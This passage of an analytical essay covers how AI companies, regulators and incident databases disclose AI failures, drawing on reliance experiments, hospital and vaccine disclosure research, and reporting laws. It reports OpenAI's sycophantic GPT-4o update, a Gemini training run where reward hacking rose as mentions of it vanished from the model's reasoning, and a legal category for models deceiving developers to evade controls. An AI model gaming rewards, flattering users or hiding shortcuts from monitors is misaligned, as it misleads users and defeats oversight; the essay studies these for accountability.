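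| 70% (correct) | 27% → 27% | 28% → 29% | 11.9 → 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 27% → 20% | 41% → 32% | 7.2 → 8.0 |

The notice and feedback made people reject more good advice from the overconfident AI. Both changes in the last row were significant, but the small improvement in accuracy was not. Over 30 photos, people made about 0.9 fewer switches to wrong answers and 1.5 fewer to right ones. Li and colleagues report the second change as a rise in "disuse" from 73% to 80%. These percentages overstate how often people rejected good advice, because the measure seems to include photos where people had already picked the right city and had no need to switch.

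The feedback alone probably doesn't explain the change, since people with the well-calibrated AI received it too and behaved almost exactly as before. More likely, people drew too broad a conclusion from hearing that the AI was overconfident. They should have read a score of 80% as about 70%, which was still better than the 65% that people averaged without help, but they came to doubt its answers as well as its scores. Trust in the AI's predictions was 5.2 out of 7 in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second, though the AI was equally accurate in both.

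The notice's wording may have encouraged this. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice the actual one. Participants later saw the AI's true accuracy in practice, but they may have remembered the more dramatic example. If the confidence scores were also no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, people could not use them selectively and could only discount them all.

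With the underconfident AI, the notice raised the share of people who recognised the problem from 29% to 76%, but people rejected about as much good advice as before. People gained most from the AI whose scores were already accurate. That suggests it is better to fix misleading scores than to explain them. However, the comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the one within each, because Li and colleagues didn't assign people to the experiments at random.

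### Presenting the algorithm as normal

Another approach changes how people see the algorithm and leaves the error as it is. In the first study of *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, 594 people read about a college's test of how it screens applicants. In the test, either an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants also read that one of the two was the conventional method, which the college had used for ten years and could hardly do without. They then rated how serious and worrying the mistake was, from 1 to 6.

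| Conventional method | Algorithm's mistake | Officer's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officer | 5.01 | 4.23 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 |

Calling the algorithm conventional narrowed the gap between its ratings and the officer's from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people rated the officer more harshly. They were barely more forgiving of the algorithm. The framing had a stronger effect on which method people recommended for the future, and could even turn them against humans who made mistakes.

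The algorithm and the officer made the same number of errors, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either. The framing seems to have shifted people's preference towards whichever method sounded established. It gave them no information about where the algorithm fails, and the study didn't ask them to accept or reject any of the algorithm's decisions. The "black box" description in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment is more promising, because in one of two samples it led more people to divide the work correctly.

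### How the methods compare

| What users learned | Effect on overreliance | Effect on under-reliance | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the aid might err | Probably increased it with poor aids | Reduced it with reliable aids | Three studies of students at one university |
| How failures feel, through practice | Reduced it for the function that had failed | Not reported | One experiment with 23 people |
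| The system's limits, in advance | Reduced it where the limits applied | Not measured directly, but trust kept growing | Simulator study with 17 people per group |
| The AI's accuracy rate | Reduced it with a poor AI | No sign of an increase with a good AI | Preregistered experiment with 545 people, using an ideal figure |
| That the AI was overconfident | Reduced it | Increased it | 84 people, compared across two experiments |
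| That the algorithm was the normal choice | Not measured | Not measured | Two studies with 1,199 people, ratings only |

Telling people about a system's limits in advance comes closest to what a news story could do. Drivers only had to read about the limits, and they became more careful in the right situations before anything had gone wrong. Practice may work as well or better. A newspaper can't offer it, but a chatbot's maker could, for example by including an invented reference in a tutorial and asking new users to find it.

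### A headline rewritten

Readers can't do much with a headline such as "AI chatbot caught making things up again". Here is a more useful notice about the same kind of failure, for a fictional product and with invented figures:

> Harbour Assistant 4.0 and 4.1 sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, mostly when users ask for precedents with web search off. In a test of 2,000 such requests, 120 answers (6%) included at least one invented decision. With search on, the figure was 8 in 2,000 (0.4%). Version 4.2, released on 3 March, cut the rate with search off from 6% to 1%. It's best to look up a decision in the court's own records and read the passage before relying on it. If you can't find it, it's best to check every other decision in the answer too.

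The evidence is strongest for explanations that name the task and what triggered the failure. The cruise control study supports including both, as does work by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people got better at catching an AI's errors after reading where it tends to fail. But a chatbot user may not notice that web search is off, whereas a driver can see when the road ahead looks difficult. The notice would work better if the product showed next to the answer whether web search was on.

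Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment supports telling users how often an AI is right overall, but no experiment described here tested separate figures for each task. The argument for separate figures is that users need them to judge when a check is worth its cost. If a check costs $5, it is worthwhile at a 6% error rate when a mistake would cost more than about $83, but at a 0.4% rate only when a mistake would cost more than $1,250. Li and colleagues' exaggerated example is a reason to give the actual figure rather than a more striking one.

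That listing the affected versions would help is only an inference. An outdated warning can do more harm than none, so users need to know when it stops applying. In the closest experiment, by Longoni and colleagues, people generalized less from one failure when a note told them that states use very different algorithms. That experiment measured how much error people expected, not whether they used the systems, and it compared separate systems rather than versions of one product.

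The suggested check has some indirect support, since tips for spotting false news seem to work better when readers can act on them, for example by looking at the source. However, some students in Bahner and colleagues' study followed the wrong diagnosis even with all the evidence in front of them. A good check should therefore have a result that is hard to misread. Searching for a decision in a court's records gives a clear result, while "review the answer carefully" leaves the user to judge by how plausible the answer looks.

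The notice doesn't explain why the assistant invents cases. Dzindolet and colleagues' results suggest that a reason could reassure people more than it should, and people can already tell from the trigger which answers to check. Some readers may still want a reason, and a company that leaves it out could look evasive.

Even a good notice may not work for long if people see it only once. At a 6% error rate, a lawyer who checks ten answers has a 54% chance of finding no invented decisions, and she might then stop checking, much as the drivers forgot limits they never encountered. The assistant could repeat the notice whenever someone asks for precedents. Nahar and colleagues' repeated warning helped a little over just 18 answers, but a lawyer who sees the same message every day may stop reading it.

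## Do organisations that disclose their own errors lose trust?

A company might fear losing customers if it published a notice like Harbour Assistant's, which admits a fault in the product. Such a notice could change how far customers trust the company, how much they use the product, and how accurate their beliefs about it are. These can change in different directions. Suppose a lawyer assumes that 1% of the assistant's answers about precedents contain an invented decision, then reads that the rate is 6% with web search off. Her belief becomes more accurate and she asks for fewer precedents, but she may trust the company more because it told her. If the company looked only at her queries, it would think the notice had backfired.

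### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Hospitals have long worried that admitting a mistake invites a lawsuit. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation found a medical error. When the investigation found no error, the health system explained why and defended itself. *Liability Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the six years before this change with the period from February 2003, when the programme was fully running, to September 2007.

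| Monthly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims per 100,000 | 4.90 | 3.77 (not significant) |
| All claims per 100,000 | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

The fall is more impressive because the later figures include claims that began with the hospital's own disclosures. The median time to settle a claim also dropped from 1.36 years to 0.95.

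Admitting errors evidently didn't lead to many more lawsuits, but it may not have caused the fall in claims either. The study had no comparison hospitals. Michigan had capped some damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years. The hospital also offered money and worked on patient safety at the same time, so we can't tell what disclosure alone would have done. Kachalia and colleagues point out that costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below what the hospital's actuaries had predicted. This is only slight evidence that the hospital's approach reduced costs, because a forecast is a poor substitute for a comparison group.

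In *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that hadn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four and got worse at none. This result is more modest than Michigan's and probably a better guide to what another hospital should expect.

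Neither study measured trust. A patient who doesn't sue may trust the hospital, or may have been paid. The share of claims that led to payment fell from 50% to 43% after the Michigan programme began. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that patients and their lawyers may be readier to believe the hospital when it denies an error because it admits other errors. Believing the hospital is sensible if it investigates well, but if its investigators miss errors, its reputation for honesty would persuade some injured patients to drop valid claims.

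Meanwhile, the number of incidents reported to the hospital's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. Reports were already rising steeply before the programme, and they include potential injuries and concerns. Since lawsuits fell, the most likely explanation is that people reported a larger share of incidents. But a newspaper reader who saw only the number of reports could easily conclude that the hospital was harming six times as many patients.

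### Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks

Health authorities are closer to an AI company's position because they address millions of people they haven't injured. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague information about a vaccine or specific information, which was favourable in some versions and unfavourable in others.

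People who read about a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and strengthened their belief in conspiracy theories. Authorities may therefore lose trust by playing down a vaccine's drawbacks.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows openness "reason-based", meaning that authorities can still answer it with reasons. But hesitancy can have a reason and still be a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vaccine prevents 1,000 serious illnesses per million people and causes ten serious side effects. Someone who learns only about the ten side effects and refuses the vaccine has a more accurate belief about side effects than before, but has made a worse decision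 because she also needed to know how many illnesses it prevents. With a chatbot, by contrast, accurate information sometimes justifies lower use, because users can stop using it for one task and keep using it for the rest.

Vaccine side effects also aren't usually the health authority's own mistake. Admitting a mistake could reduce trust more than disclosing a risk does, but the experiments didn't test that.

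Openness about doubt can do harm when the doubt isn't justified. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public information on vaccines and autism. The old text said there was no link, and the new one emphasised that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read one of these texts or were in a control group. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

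A well-calibrated person could reasonably trust an agency less for exaggerating doubts about vaccines, but would not think worse of the vaccines because of it. An AI company could make the same mistake as the agency by warning that its chatbot may be wrong about anything, when nearly all the errors in its tests fall in a few kinds of task. The warning would sound humble but give users a less accurate picture of the chatbot's reliability.

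Stating uncertainty that matches the evidence seems to reduce trust much less. Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range instead of a single figure for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not reduce people's belief in the statistics or their intention to take the vaccine. When the results were later worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence. An AI company that forecasts an error rate of 2% to 6% might likewise lose less trust than one that promised 2% if the rate turns out to be 5%.

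Poor communication about one product may also damage trust in others. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of this group said key information was missing. However, these are people's own explanations for their change of mind, and those who already distrust a vaccine may be inclined to blame the officials promoting it.

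### When psychologists couldn't repeat their results

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published studies and often failed to get the same results. This "replication crisis" resembles an AI company admitting that its past output was unreliable, because psychologists exposed the problem in their own field.

Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) found in *No Replication, no Trust?* that learning about low replicability reduced people's trust in psychology. They tried to repair that trust by telling people about open science practices, explaining that hidden differences between studies might account for the failed replications, or saying that replicability had improved, but none of the three worked.

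Some readers may have been right not to regain their trust. If a reader assumed that 80% of published findings would hold up and learns that only 40% do, her trust should fall. An explanation that brought it back to 80% would make her belief less accurate, like the explanations in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments that increased reliance even on poor aids. Her distrust is harder to defend if she hears that new studies replicate more often, believes it, and still trusts them no more than the old ones.

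Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, notes that in Wingen and colleagues' work, people's trust was higher when the rate of successful replications was higher to begin with. It may be easier to keep trust by being reliable than to regain it with an announcement.

A fuller account of the reforms worked better than the short texts in earlier studies. In *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science*, 390 people watched a video about the crisis, and some of them saw a version that also covered the reforms in detail. Those who learned about the reforms trusted researchers and current findings more, but trusted past findings less.

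This is the most encouraging result here, because people separated the old output from the new. Lee and See would call this temporal specificity. A chatbot user would do the same if she trusted references from version 4.2 but still doubted those she had saved from version 4.0. But everyone in the experiment heard about the crisis, so we can't tell whether the reforms restored trust to its original level. A video about reforms also doesn't prove that they worked, and viewers were justified in revising their opinion of current research only to the extent that the reforms had made it more reliable.

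### Confessing before someone else tells

Crisis communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before a journalist or a rival does. In a mock trial described in *Softening the blow* (2014), jurors found a defendant more credible, and were less likely to convict him, if his own side revealed the incriminating evidence before the prosecution did.

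Studies disagree about which companies benefit from disclosing bad news first. *Softening the blow* found that it helped some companies but made no difference to those with a good reputation. Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) found that it increased both trust in an organisation with a good reputation and people's willingness to buy from it. They used invented scenarios with 273 Dutch participants, so the findings may differ because of the particular stories people read.

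Self-disclosure also seems to work only if people don't see it as a tactic. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it was effective when participants weren't explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. Readers of an AI company's blog usually know that the company has something to sell, so self-disclosure may work less well there.

All these experiments compare an organisation that reveals a problem with one whose problem comes out anyway. But when a company is deciding whether to publish a fault, there is often a chance that nobody else may ever find it. If the fault would have stayed hidden, disclosing it could well reduce trust in the company, even if being exposed would reduce it more.

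### Blaming the algorithm

A company that admits an error also chooses how to describe its cause. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people often think better of a brand when an algorithm made the mistake than when its employees did. In one experiment, 157 people read that an electronics retailer had run a charity campaign with an offensive slogan about COVID-19. They could then donate part of their $1.50 fee through the retailer, and gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. Srinivasan and Abi argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see it as less capable of intending and acting.

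The advantage disappeared or reversed when the algorithm seemed more human. The table shows brand ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| What went wrong | Algorithm's error | Employees' error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
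| Offensive tweets, machine learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, wrong test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, unfair personality ratings | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Unsuitable clothes, customer not involved | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes, customer chose with the stylist | 3.41 | 3.48 |

A chatbot learns from data, converses with its users and may have a human name. People also ask it for subjective judgements. Each of these features removed or reversed the advantage in the experiments, so a chatbot's maker shouldn't count on any leniency. Most of the brands in these stories only used an algorithm, but a chatbot's maker built it, so the maker can hardly present the algorithm's mistake as somebody else's.

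These results can be reconciled with Jones-Jang and Park's finding that people judged an AI doctor or jury more harshly than humans, because their participants rated the fairness of the decision rather than the brand. People can think an algorithm did badly and still blame the company less than they would for a human's error. If so, saying "our algorithm made an error" would protect the company while encouraging distrust of algorithms, including other companies'.

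The comparison is also imperfect, because most people in the charity experiment who read that an algorithm had designed the advertisement apparently still blamed the managers. Those who read about the algorithm rated the extent to which a human at the company had caused the error at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

### What carries over to AI

The Michigan patients had a specific injury and a doctor they could question, and the hospital could offer them money. Most people who read an AI company's report of a fault have never been harmed by it and don't know anyone at the company. They get neither the personal apology nor the compensation that may have done much to keep the patients from suing. The hospital evidence would apply better to a company that contacted the lawyers who had received invented citations, told them which answers were wrong and paid for the damage than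 to one that published a report.

The vaccine experiments are more relevant to ordinary readers, who have to decide whether to use a product in future. They suggest that describing a fault plainly could reduce use of an AI company's product but increase trust in the company. But Petersen and colleagues studied trust in public health authorities, and people may be less willing to credit a business with good motives.

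More trust in the company is not necessarily good for its users. Someone might admire a company for admitting that its chatbot invents references, and then check the references less often because the company seems honest. In the terms used earlier, their criterion would have fallen with no gain in sensitivity. The company's honesty is a good reason to believe its error figures, and those figures are a reason to check the references.

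None of the studies described here tested what happens when an AI developer admits a fault in its own model. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for the Avianca story. One group would learn about the invented references from the chatbot's maker, another would get the same facts from a journalist, and all participants would also rate their trust in the company. If the maker's admission raised trust, but people who read it accepted as many invented references as people who had read unrelated news, the admission would have helped the company but not its users.

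### Keeping trust without deserving it

An organisation deserves trust if it finds its faults, reports the important ones and fixes them. But it can keep trust by doing much less, as long as people can't see what it leaves out. A company that knows of ten faults and publishes the two mildest may look more open than one that has found no faults to publish.

Some advice to companies is openly about appearances. In another of Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, 368 people read about a car recall and how the maker would prevent a repeat. When an algorithm had caused the error, they rated the brand 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. Srinivasan and Abi conclude that companies should publicise technological supervision but not supervision by managers. In *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan told Brooks, "If you're using humans, it may be wiser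 to not publicize it."

Participants had no evidence about which kind of supervision prevents more errors, so the ratings measure only which promise sounds better. Users need to know whether a person has already reviewed a chatbot's answer when they decide whether to check it themselves, and a company that hid this to protect its brand would make that decision harder.

Apologies can also benefit the organisation. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites an analysis of American states with laws that stop plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Malpractice payments there were $32,342 (13%) lower than in states without such a law. Patients who received an apology may have wanted less money, or some may have settled for less than they were owed, and we can't tell which from the amounts paid.

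A disclosure is stronger evidence of an organisation's honesty when a less honest organisation would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or calculating. A candid company has a 90% chance of disclosing a serious fault. A calculating one has a 60% chance if it expects a newspaper to run the story the next day, but only 10% if outsiders are unlikely to find out. If the company discloses the fault just before the story runs, the reader should think it 60% likely to be candid, compared with 90% if outsiders were unlikely to find out. Rewarding all disclosures equally therefore gives calculating companies undeserved credit, but dismissing them all as public relations leaves candid companies with no reason to volunteer the next one.

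## What should AI companies and incident databases publish?

A company that admits a fault also has to decide how much detail to give, and to whom. OpenAI had to decide this twice in one week in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT agree with people too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

### Two accounts of one update

OpenAI began releasing the update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a short first account and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after an outage.

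The second account explains how the fault arose. During training, a model learns to produce responses that score well on several measures, and OpenAI had added a new measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give a response a thumbs-up just because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new measure and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

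An engineer at another company can learn from this to measure sycophancy before every release and not to rely on a trial that mainly shows whether users like the model.

Users learn less from OpenAI's account. It describes the behaviour, such as validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, and gives the dates, so someone who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to quit her job could ask again. But OpenAI gave no failure rate, so she can't tell whether the update spoiled one answer in three or one in 300, or how much better the restored version was.

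OpenAI also promised to explain the known limitations of future updates, including small ones. That could help users more than a post-mortem, because they would learn about a weakness before encountering it, like the drivers who read an accurate description of their cruise control.

### Rates that most users can't apply

AI companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. These cards have become longer. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google's document came out weeks after the model and that a governance expert called it "meager". Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to a newer model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, most of them about severe dangers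 such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The Gemini report does give rates. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its analysis of a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Google was studying the effect on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that doesn't really do the task. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

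These figures are valuable to people who monitor AI systems but no use to an office worker deciding whether to check a reference, since the run was not part of any model that Google released. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which explains what different kinds of test can reveal and where they fall short, is also mainly for specialists. Some system cards include rates of factual error, but usually on a fixed set of test questions that may be much harder or easier than the office worker's.

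### What incident databases can count

Groups outside the AI companies also collect reports of failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors decide whether each one describes a harm or near-harm involving AI. AIAAIC, an independent collection started in 2019, also includes controversies, such as a protest against a surveillance system that works as intended. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news articles about AI incidents.

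All three depend heavily on the press, so they usually miss failures that no journalist covers. They also don't include the number of uses, so a system with more entries may actually fail less often. Suppose a database holds 40 entries for one chatbot and ten for another. If people have used the first 4 billion times and the second 200 million times, the first has one entry per 100 million uses and the second has one per 20 million, which is five times the rate. Even this would be a rate of entries rather than failures, because most failures never reach a database.

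Reporting percentages of entries doesn't solve the problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database and counted those that all three attributed to overreliance. The number grew as AI spread, and overreliance made up a sustained share of entries over the past decade. But a wave of deepfake fraud would lower that share even if users were just as careless as before. Under-reliance hardly ever produces an entry, because nothing visibly goes wrong when someone ignores a right answer.

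Companies can measure common failures far better than any incident database can. If experts check a random sample of 10,000 answers and find 60 wrong, the error rate is 0.6%, give or take about 0.15 percentage points. But a sample this size can miss rare failures entirely. If the experts find no failures of some dangerous kind, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, which could still mean up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. So companies should publish sampled rates for everyday errors, and incident reports remain necessary for rare, severe ones.

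### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on the severe ones. The table shows the main reporting duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Duty | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | Some enforcement decisions, but not the reports |
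| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | The AI Office | Without undue delay | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An annual report by that office |

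Article 73 covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets benefits. Their providers must report any incident that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives them ten days to report a death and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first, but they must then investigate and correct the fault.

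It's doubtful that anyone has to file such a report yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay provision does not mention Article 73, but it covers the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those dates. Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Guidance on the reporting duty was due in August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft.

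The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) names early detection of risks and accountability as purposes of the duty to report such incidents. In the draft guidance itself, the European Commission (2025) adds that reporting makes high-risk systems more transparent and ultimately builds public trust. But the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. The AI Office, which handles systems whose maker also built the underlying model, has to publish the decisions in which it finds a breach or accepts a company's binding commitments. The public could therefore read about a company that broke the rules, but not about an incident that was fixed without such a decision. If public trust rose anyway, it would be based on the existence of the reporting system and not on how often the AI fails.

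The separate duty in Article 55 is already being tested. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Commentators still disagree about which incidents companies must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI might have reported more than it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

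California's law applies to developers of the largest models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is loss of control over a model, and the second is tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), but these count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they can't use the state's public records law to read the developers' reports. New York's law covers similar events but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

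None of these laws would have required a report about the Avianca brief. The EU's rules treat AI used for legal research as high-risk when courts use it, but not when lawyers do. OpenAI's sycophantic update would probably not have required a report under the two American laws, and would probably have required one under the EU's only if it had led to something as serious as a death. The failures that most users encounter still become public only if the company chooses to disclose them or a journalist takes an interest.

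### How aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent more than two million reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, issue alerts about urgent hazards, and put a selection of reports in a public database.

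The FAA will also generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation that it learns of by other means, if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. Aviation therefore combines confidential reports of near misses with public reports of accidents, so it is a poor argument for keeping everything secret or for publishing everything at once.

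NASA's system can show that pilots make a given mistake and how it happens, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know, but not how often, because reporting is voluntary.

AI companies could copy most of this, but anonymity would be harder because only a few companies build leading AI models, while thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports. A report about "a chatbot with 500 million weekly users" would have identified OpenAI. Confidential reporting might work better for the companies' employees, who see near misses that never reach users. They could describe a test that missed a fault without identifying the company that ran it.

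### Is publication worth the distrust?

Accountability is one reason to publish AI failures that doesn't depend on how users react. A woman whose home care has been cut can't appeal a software error nobody has told her about, and a regulator can't judge whether a repair was adequate if it never hears of the fault.

Another reason to publish is that engineers can prevent errors that users would otherwise have to catch. The selective user in the first section learned where to check and so accepted 40 of 100 wrong answers instead of 80, but she also rejected 18 more right ones. Suppose instead that she learns nothing, but her chatbot's engineers read about another company's failure and cut the number of wrong answers from 100 to 50. She still accepts 80% of them, which is also 40, and she rejects no more right answers than before. The fix also helps users who never saw the news. Publication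 can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve users' judgement, or makes some of them a little more cynical.

If people discover that a company hid a fault, they have reason to doubt the company's honesty as well as its product. They may then disbelieve its true statements, including an accurate notice about the next fault.

Some evidence also supports critics of careless publication. In an experiment by Hoes and colleagues, news coverage of misinformation made Americans doubt true claims about as much as false ones. Frequent reports of AI incidents could similarly reduce trust in correct answers. A company that discloses its failures may also look worse than one that hides them. And people stop reading notices when they get too many. If a lawyer receives 100 a month and two concern her work, the other 98 are false alarms to her, and Parasuraman and Riley traced much of the disuse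 of automation to false alarms.

These objections mostly concern what the general public hears and how it is presented. They are not reasons to hide a fault from engineers or regulators.

### Why companies stay silent

Companies also have reasons of their own to publish too little. The following figures are invented, but they show how the incentives work.

Suppose four equally large companies sell AI, and a publicized failure at one of them costs the industry $100 million in lost business. Of that, $40 million comes from customers who leave the company that failed. The other $60 million comes from people who now distrust AI in general, and it falls equally on all four companies. The company that failed loses $40 million plus a quarter of the $60 million, or $55 million. Spending $70 million to prevent the failure would have been worthwhile for the industry but not for the company.

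A company that finds a fault after release must also decide whether to publish it. Suppose publishing would cost $20 million in bad press, while keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost $100 million. The expected cost of silence is then only $10 million. Fines at today's level hardly change this. A $1 million fine, the maximum per violation under SB 53, would add $100,000 to the expected cost of silence.

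A reporting duty that applies to every company can change both calculations. If all four have to report, a report no longer singles out one company, so the bad press might cost $5 million instead of $20 million. Inspections and employees who know the rules might raise the chance of exposure to 30%. Silence would then cost $30 million on average, so publishing would be much cheaper.

The duty also affects prevention if the public can compare companies. If reports name each company and measure failures in the same way, more of the distrust should fall on the company with the worst record. If general distrust made up only $20 million of the $100 million, the company responsible would lose $85 million ($80 million plus $5 million), so spending $70 million on prevention would pay for itself. Some evidence suggests that people can make this distinction. Longoni and colleagues' participants generalized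 less after reading that states' algorithms differ, and Americans' trust in the leading AI brands has moved in different directions.

Anonymous totals could make users more cynical. A Californian who reads that developers reported 12 critical incidents last year, but not which developers, can only think worse of all of them, including those that had no incidents. The summary may still help lawmakers.

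Reporting duties also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The deadlines in Article 73 of the EU's law run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that runs few checks will have little to report. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as they are in use. To allow fair comparisons, each company should publish how much it checked as well as what it found. A company that examined a million answers and found 50 serious faults may well be safer than one that examined a thousand and found none.

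Robotaxis come closest to this arrangement today, since companies must report crashes and Waymo also publishes the miles its cars drive. But the comparison leaves out incidents without a crash, such as those on California's freeways.

### A report in three layers

Users, specialists and regulators need different things, so a company could write one report with a layer for each.

| Layer | What it contains | Who sees it | What supports it |
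|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The affected task, the trigger, the error rate, the versions and a check to make | Everyone, inside the product when they do that task | Experiments on parts of it, mostly with simpler systems |
| Specialists | The cause, the timeline, the tests that missed the fault, how the company measured the rate, and whether the repair worked | Everyone, in a public report | Aviation's experience and OpenAI's example, but no experiment |
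| Regulators | Details of the people harmed, logs, near misses, and security flaws that remain open | The regulator, until publication is safe | Existing law and practice, but little evidence yet about AI |

OpenAI's second account of the sycophantic update would already make a good specialist layer if it included rates. A user layer might have read like this, with invented figures:

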